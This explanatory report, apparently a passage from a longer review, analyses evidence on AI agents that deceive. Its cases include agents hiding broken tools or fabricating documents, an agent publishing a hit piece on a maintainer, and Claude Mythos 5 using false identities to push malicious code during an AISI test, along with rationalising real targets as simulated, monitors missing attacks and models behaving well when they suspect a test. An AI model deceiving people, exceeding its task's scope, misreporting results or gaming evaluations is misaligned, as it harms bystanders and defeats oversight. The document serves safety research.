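| Ordinary phishing email | Slight | 12% |
| Human experts | One email written to suit the whole group | 54% |
| AI | A different email for each person | 54% |
| AI, with human corrections where needed | A different email for each person | 56% |

The AI's emails clearly worked better than ordinary phishing, but it is much less certain that they worked as well as the experts' emails. Each group had about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each email to one person.

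The difference in cost is more convincing. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to look up one person and write a personalised email by hand, while the AI did both for about four cents. An attacker could therefore afford to send personalised emails to far more people, even if each email were no more persuasive than an expert's.

Other features of the study make its click rates hard to apply elsewhere. Participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 participants either clicked or collected their reward within a week, so some probably never checked their inbox. Most real attacks also need the victim to enter a password or open a file after clicking.

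Heiding and colleagues also tested models as a defence against phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. The second result is only weak evidence that the model rarely flags legitimate emails, because a filter that wrongly flagged 15% of them would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right.

Newer work hasn't settled how often people would click on phishing emails written by today's models. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites serious ethical problems with testing such emails on the people they target, so it asked participants to rate how suspicious the emails seemed. One group rated AI-written phishing emails and the other rated phishing emails from real attacks, with some harmless emails mixed in for both. Such ratings can show whether an email looks convincing, but a busy person may click on an email that they would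 distrust if asked to judge it.

### Agents that misreport their work

Much of the research on deception concerns agents that mislead their own users. In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated firm, put it under pressure to perform and gave it an insider tip. Nobody told it to lie, but they reported that it could trade on the tip and then hide the reason from its simulated manager. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DecepEval* that this study covered one scenario and one kind of inducement, pressure. The study therefore could not show how common such deception is across different jobs.

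Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models on 200 ordinary office tasks that had something wrong with them, such as a broken tool or a missing file. They called the behaviour they were looking for upward deception, after the way employees hide failures from their superiors. Their definition compares the agent's final report, R, with the record of what it did, τ. A function Φ gives 1 if the goal g appears to have been achieved and 0 if not. Upward deception occurs when

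Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

which means that the report indicates success while the record shows failure.

When the tool for reading files was broken, GPT-4.1 did best but failed to mention the problem in 27.5% of cases. Kimi K2 failed to mention it in 97.5%. In another set of tasks, the requested file was unreadable but a similar one was in the same folder. GLM-4.5 answered from the wrong file without saying so 90% of the time. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote a fake one and presented it as the original.

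The definition doesn't require intent to mislead, so a high rate may partly reflect carelessness. Guo and colleagues also found that strict answer formats made the problem much more frequent. An agent that must pick a multiple-choice answer has little room to explain that it never opened the file. This doesn't excuse the false documents, though, since creating one takes deliberate extra work. Prompts intended to prevent the behaviour reduced it only slightly.

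Xu and colleagues measured how much an agent's circumstances affect whether it deceives people. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks across 28 professional fields. Both tasks in a pair had the same facts and tools and allowed an honest response, but one added an inducement to deceive: pressure, a reward, weak checks or conflicting goals. For example, a task might include a warning that the agent would be replaced if it missed a deadline. The table shows deception rates for five of the nine models tested, first without and then with an inducement.

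| Model | Using tools and reporting results | Coding | Long-running tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 64.4% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% → 80.6% | 4.3% → 21.9% | 21.7% → 99.5% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% → 27.1% | 2.2% → 10.7% | 33.1% → 94.0% |

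Inducements increased deception in all nine models and all three kinds of task. A low rate of deception without an inducement did not guarantee a low rate with one. Grok 4.5, for example, deceived in only 3% of long-running tasks without an inducement, far less often than Claude Opus 5, but in nearly all of them with one.

An AI judge, Claude Fable 5, decided which responses were deceptive. It agreed with human volunteers in 97 of 100 sampled cases. An error rate of around 3% is larger than some of GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rates without inducements, so those low rates are approximate, but it is far too small to explain increases of 30 percentage points or more.

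The rates are a limited measure of lying for two reasons. In the coding tasks, an agent that games its tests counts as deceptive even if it tells nobody anything false. Some inducements also come close to requests for a false report, as when a department insists that the agent keep a conclusion that the evidence contradicts. An honest agent should still refuse, but giving in to such pressure is a different problem from deceiving people without encouragement.

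### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR has collected cases from outside such experiments. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have completed them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

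METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains the examples behind this finding. By June, it listed 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scored each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide evidence), and counted 25 that involved both. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

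METR's idea of deception is broader than lying. It also includes erasing evidence, discouraging a user from looking into a false statement, and choosing a method because it is less likely to get the agent caught, so the 25 incidents may not all involve lying.

They also can't provide a rate, because METR didn't choose the incidents at random:

- **METR's own capability tests (18 incidents).** METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and picked the most interesting after a quick review.
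- **Public documents (24).** An AI agent searched for incidents, and METR included every individual one with enough detail. It believes most of them happened during real use.
- **AI companies (2).** Companies taking part in METR's assessment shared these anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so its catalogue usefully complements work like *DecepEval*. But 21 of the 24 public incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. This probably reflects how much Anthropic discloses more than how its models compare with others. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. It also used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade severity within each of its broad levels, which weakens the scoring because seven of the incidents involved that model.

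The most reassuring finding was that no agent had taken effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it. This conclusion needs some qualification because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts in July, though the known falsifications were easy to spot.

The catalogue mostly concerns agents that misled the person they were working for, not outsiders like the maintainer of myNetwork.

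### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026, five months before the AISI incident, an agent also put pressure on an open-source maintainer. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice and of harming the project (Willison, 2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up their own AI agents.

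The agent's operator later published an anonymous statement, which Shambaugh quotes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In it, the operator called the agent a kind of social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand. The operator usually sent the agent only a few words at a time, often telling it to answer comments itself. After the post drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally but left it running for six days.

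The agent's published instructions did not tell it to attack or deceive anyone, but they described it as a programming god, told it not to stand down when it was right, and allowed it to edit those instructions. Shambaugh's careful personal estimate was a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. The agent researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have, which supports the first explanation. But the operator is anonymous, and the public can see only what the agent did on GitHub and its blog.

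The dispute is better evidence that agents will pressure people than that they will deceive them. MJ Rathbun was openly an AI agent and attacked Shambaugh under its usual name. Its post contained factual errors, but language models often make things up without any plan to mislead. The agent later published an apology.

### Was AISI's case the first of its kind?

Of the cases below, only the AISI incident combines a real person, no instruction to deceive and a sustained false identity.

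| Case | Did anyone tell or encourage the agent to deceive? | Was the person real? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the hired worker, 2023 | Partly: it had a false name, but no known instruction to deny being an AI | Yes | One lie, after which the worker kept helping |
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2023 | Not told, but under pressure | No | The model could hide the reason for a trade from its manager |
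| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | 54% clicked on fully AI-written emails |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | No | No | 27.5–97.5% of failures with a broken tool went unreported |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Encouraged in one version of each task | No | Inducements increased deception in all nine models |
| METR's catalogue, 2026 | Excludes tests designed to provoke bad behaviour | Varies: real use and METR's own tests | At least 25 of 44 incidents involved deception |
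| matplotlib, 2026 | Not according to the operator, but told not to stand down | Yes | Public pressure without a hidden identity |
| AISI, July 2026 | Not told, but not forbidden | Yes | Several false identities used to push malicious code |

AISI's claims about the incident concern only what AISI itself had observed. It wrote that "this is the first time we have seen" risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* quotes a version limited to "deception of this severity" against a real person. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the incident the clearest example it had seen. No published evidence contradicts these statements.

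GPT-4 deceived a real person without instructions in 2023, subject to the reservation about its false name. About two weeks before AISI's incident, one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face submitted malicious code there with a harmless-sounding description. According to SC Media (2026), AISI's technical report describes its incident as one of the first documented cases of social engineering against real people by an agent trying to complete an evaluation. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly calls it "among the first publicly disclosed incidents" of deception aimed at identified people. Given the earlier cases, "among the first" is more accurate than "first".

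AISI's agent kept up a false story while a real person openly challenged it, and this persistence was new. GPT-4 told one lie in answer to one question, and the models in the phishing experiment sent emails without having to defend them. The Record distinguishes the case from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents because the agent's main strategy was social rather than technical. That fairly describes how the agent tried to gain access, although it was still trying to plant malicious code.

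The agents acted "without specific prompting", but AISI's prompt had encouraged persistence, and some agents wrongly believed that they couldn't succeed within the rules. *DecepEval*'s results suggest that such conditions can greatly increase deception even when nobody asks for it. The model is still responsible for staying honest, but these conditions make it harder to know how the same agent would behave under less pressure.

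Earlier cases may still emerge. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time, and Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January.

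## Whether the agents knew their targets were real

The agent that lied to the maintainer of myNetwork wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was a fictional character, planted by AISI as part of the exercise. The maintainer faced the same risk whether or not the agent believed this. If it did, it did not mean to deceive a real person, and the incident mainly shows that a capable agent can badly misjudge whether its surroundings are real. If it knew the maintainer was real, it was willing to deceive a person to win a hacking exercise, and might do the same in other jobs that involve people.

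Three questions are easy to confuse: what the agent believed its target was, whether it meant to deceive anyone, and whether it knew it was acting outside its task. The answer to one doesn't determine the others. A human tester who has a company's permission to trick its receptionist knows the receptionist is real and means to deceive them, but stays in scope. An agent that openly attacks a stranger's server, convinced it is a practice target, goes out of scope without meaning to deceive anyone.

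### What the agents wrote about their targets

| Agent | What it took the target to be | Did it try to create a false belief? | Did it recognise the limits of its task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 at Irregular | A real company, probably taking part in the exercise | None reported | Assumed it had permission, but conceded otherwise when questioned |
| Claude Mythos 5 at Irregular | Possibly the real internet, then a simulation | Yes, it passed off malware as a package the company needed | Called real publication unacceptable, then carried on |
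| Anthropic's research model at Irregular | A replica of the internet, then a real company | None reported | Yes, once it recognised the company, and it stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 at AISI | The real GitHub, with a maintainer planted for the exercise | Yes, with false identities | Treated the maintainer as the intended route |
| Some OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | A service outside their task | Yes, mainly to fool the scorer | Yes, and they joined the attack anyway |

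Opus 4.7 was wrong more often about whether it had permission than about whether its target was real. Anthropic paused its run at various points and asked whether the target was a real operating company. It said yes 89% of the time, but it also said in 75% of its answers that it had authorisation. When Anthropic asked it for probabilities, it put the chance that the target was a real company with no connection to the exercise at 25% on average, but it still went on to delete a user's account.

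It raised the question of permission on its own in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, it admitted every time that nobody had. A registration record proving the company was years old did not change its behaviour. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it acted against the site from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut the share to zero.

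Mythos 5 came closer to recognising that its target was real. It began to doubt that the site was staged when it encountered PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups. But Anthropic reported in July that the model dismissed those doubts because it didn't recognise the organisations that issued the site's security certificates, which were genuine, and took the 2026 date on the computers as proof of staging. The mistake about the date is understandable, because a model learns from text written before its release, so the current date can seem to be in the future. Mythos 5 never reconsidered, and when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

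The research model did more to find out. After its target shut down, it spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the internet. Some of its evidence supported this, such as implausibly fast replies. Much later, it recognised a company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic saw this as hopeful because the newest of the three models had behaved best. But in Anthropic's later replays, which started from the moment of recognition, that model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further block of ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

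The agent at AISI reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews, but it seems to have thought the developers were part of the exercise. The two beliefs are compatible, because a test designer could open an account for an invented person on a real website. Mythos 5 often made this distinction. Anthropic later gave it simulated hacking tasks that could not be solved within the permitted scope. In 24% of the runs where it did severe harm, it described the network as real and the people on it as bots or actors. In the other 76%, it seemed to treat everything as simulated.

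The agent had poor grounds for thinking the maintainer was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models about this and listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers. The most common, in about nine in ten answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude, which any programmer who uses Claude might have. Other answers treated an invitation to contribute as bait. Some arguments were circular. They assumed that the exercise had a solution and concluded that the only route the agent had found must be the intended one, so the person it led to must be part of the exercise. On an impossible task, this argument will always lead an agent to treat someone as part of the exercise.

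In the OpenAI agents' written reasoning, Greenblatt and the METR researchers found that some agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and joined it anyway. Mistakenly believing the target wasn't real couldn't have excused these agents, because they already knew the attack was out of scope.

### Were the models playing a role they had been given?

The most charitable reading is that the models were following a scenario they believed was fictional. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. On this view, Mythos 5 attacked real targets without knowing they were real.

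Two of Anthropic's experiments support this reading. In its simulated tasks, Mythos 5 never did severe harm in a run where it described both the network and the people as real. Researchers also replayed the PyPI run with one added line stating plainly that a server was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route in these replays, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it, as one would expect from a model that thinks an attack is acceptable only inside the exercise.

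But a false statement in a prompt can excuse a mistake only for so long. Suppose it leaves an agent 95% sure that everything is simulated. Suppose also that the agent keeps meeting signs of reality, such as a genuine certificate, that would turn up on every real network but in only one simulation in ten. If the signs are independent, the agent's confidence that everything is simulated should fall as follows:

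- after one sign: 66%
- after two signs: 16%
- after three signs: 2%

The figures are invented, but Mythos 5 spent more than 1,800 actions online at Irregular and had far more than three chances to reconsider.

The excuse is weaker still for AISI's agent, because AISI had never told it that it was offline. However, compaction contributed to the mistake. The summaries that replaced older parts of the record described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", and the agent then read its own earlier guess as established fact. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral ones before running their experiments, and Mythos 5 still attacked, so the wording can't have been the whole cause.

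### Carelessness and convenient conclusions

Anthropic and AISI now both favour the less charitable explanation that the models were so focused on finishing the task that they ignored possible harm and misread evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic calls these faults recklessness and biased reasoning, and AISI calls the second "motivated reasoning".

The best evidence comes from AISI's replays of its own incident. Järviniemi and colleagues paused the run just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 facts to the agent's summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 facts, it carried on with the attack or prepared to do so in all 25 replays. When the researchers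 also added a section telling it outright not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 replays.

These results are hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake, since the model could evidently reach the right conclusion but didn't act on it. But they may overstate how likely the model would be to behave this way from a fresh start, because every replay began partway through an attack. Anthropic suspects that the momentum of an attack already under way influenced its own models.

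Like Mythos 5, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) attacked in many replays where, when asked, they said that a real person would suffer. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 never did this.

Anthropic found the same gap at Irregular. It replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan. With stronger signs that the network was real, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It took actions outside the sandbox about 45% of the time either way. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only 1% as real and described 72% as part of the simulation.

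The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers asked the copies a direct question and nobody had asked the agent. But Mythos 5 did take a view on most of the evidence, and that view was wrong. An agent that wasn't thinking about whether its targets were real would have said nothing, as Mythos 5 did for the remaining 27%.

The clearly invalid arguments that AISI collected all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. An agent that is merely bad at judging evidence should sometimes make the opposite mistake and take a simulated person for a real one. Mythos 5 also made more of these invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

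Sometimes Mythos 5's own estimate of the chance that its target was real should have stopped it. In one replay, it put that chance at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it called the number "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. A careful person wouldn't publish malware with a 5% chance of reaching strangers, or lower the estimate just because it had become inconvenient.

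AISI suspects that training favours this habit, because a model that decides a website is fake can earn rewards through shortcuts that a more scrupulous model would refuse. However, AISI lacks detailed information about how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic found something like this in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training attempts, many of them in faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. But biased reasoning as a whole didn't become more common during training, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause.

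### The case for deliberate deception

Mythos 5 meant to mislead the maintainer, whatever it thought the maintainer was. It presented a second identity as an independent reviewer and changed its story when challenged, which it couldn't have done by accident. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

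It is much less clear whether Mythos 5 was also dishonest about its beliefs, though Anthropic has some evidence that it was. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions at Irregular might do real harm, it admitted the possibility in 13% of answers. That rose to 27% when they presented the question as a private note that no operator would read. If it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it switched 56% of the time to claiming complete certainty that there was none, and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Its answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest reports of one belief.

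Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tools found a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text expressed doubt. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

There are good reasons not to draw a stronger conclusion. Anthropic found no sign in Mythos 5's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. In AISI's replays, it wrote openly about how to disguise its malicious code, which would be strange if it wanted to hide its intentions from readers of the transcript. Neither organisation found a goal beyond the assigned task. AISI concluded in August that the agent had acted to solve the cyber range and that deception was a by-product.

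Carelessness combined with self-serving reasoning therefore best explains what Mythos 5 did. Misinformation explains more of what Opus 4.7 and the research model did. Anthropic had told both that they were offline, and both responded when they learned that they lacked permission or that a target was real, though the research model did so unreliably. Anthropic also replayed the research model's run with an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

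The deception at AISI is nearly as serious if carelessness explains it. An agent that lies only to people it believes are fake is safe only if it is right about who is fake, and Mythos 5 tended to judge in its own favour.

### What written reasoning can show

Nearly all of this evidence is text the models wrote, either while working or in answer to questions. Such text is a good guide to an agent's plans because researchers can check those plans against the agent's later actions, but they have no comparable way to check what an agent says it believes.

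A model may also not hold one steady belief about whether its targets are real, so whether it knew may depend on the point in the run. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 the same question at many points in the PyPI run. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of answers. That share had fallen to around 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online. It rose again to about 40% after a later compaction.

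The results also depended on the wording of the question. Järviniemi and colleagues found a gap between what six models said and what they did when the question was whether an attack would harm a real person. The gap was clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

The models often didn't say whether they believed their targets were real. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which it attacked. When that reasoning was absent, the model may not have considered the question, or may have considered it without writing it down.

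Changing the evidence and observing what the agent does is more informative, because it doesn't rely on the agent to describe itself correctly. Anthropic used such experiments to learn that permission affected what Opus 4.7 did and that Mythos 5 responded only to an unmistakable statement. But another AI model usually simulates the outside world in these experiments, and the simulation may be unconvincing.

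A monitor can do worse when it reads the agent's reasoning. The monitor that missed the PyPI attack flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. But the monitor caught the research model's attack only because the model wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had done. Evaluators probably need one monitor that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't.

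### Suspecting a test

In a simulated test, a model that thinks its targets are fake may attack them more readily than it would attack real ones, which makes it seem more dangerous than it is. Researchers call this suspicion simulation awareness. Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that somebody is testing its alignment, can have the opposite effect, because the model may behave unusually well.

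In AISI's 100 simulated hacking scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its command results were fabricated, which was true. It may therefore have attacked more often than it would on the real internet, although its targets were out of scope even within the scenario. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Later Claude models raised it much more often and attacked far less.

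According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater suspicion explains the improvement. Anthropic has some direct evidence for training, because adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in tests it had kept separate from training. But those tests were also simulations, so suspicion could have affected them. AISI's position, that it can't confidently credit better alignment, is easier to defend.

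Järviniemi and colleagues found that in AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 in only 0.3%. This improvement would be excellent news if it carried over to real work.

To see why it might not, suppose that a model suspects a test in 95% of runs and misbehaves in 3% of all runs. (Both figures are invented.) If a is its rate of misbehaviour when suspicious and b its rate when not, then

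0.95a + 0.05b = 0.03.

If suspicion makes no difference, both rates are 3%. If the model never misbehaves when suspicious, a is zero and b is 0.03 / 0.05, or 60%. The test result is therefore consistent with both a model that rarely misbehaves and one that usually misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

Evaluators could look only at the runs in which the model expressed no suspicion, but in a test of 300 runs, only about 15 would remain. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 15, it could still misbehave up to 18% of the time when it suspects nothing. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

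Greater realism might reduce the suspicion, but it would also make real people and systems harder to tell apart from simulated ones. Evaluators already fill their simulations with convincing companies, websites and people. A model that has met many of these has some reason to assume that the next convincing stranger is simulated too, but the stranger in July was real. Less realistic simulations would be easier to distinguish from real systems, but good behaviour in them would be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

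AISI recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. This is sensible, because models sometimes say this when their surroundings are real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement that found such statements in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks its surroundings are simulated would therefore sometimes do so during ordinary work.

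Developers can make a model's beliefs about whether its targets are real matter less by training it not to deceive or attack anyone outside the stated scope, whether or not they seem real. Evaluators could then test the model with out-of-scope people it correctly believes are fictional. Knowing they were fictional would no longer excuse a failure, but a model that suspected an alignment test could still pass by behaving well only during the test.
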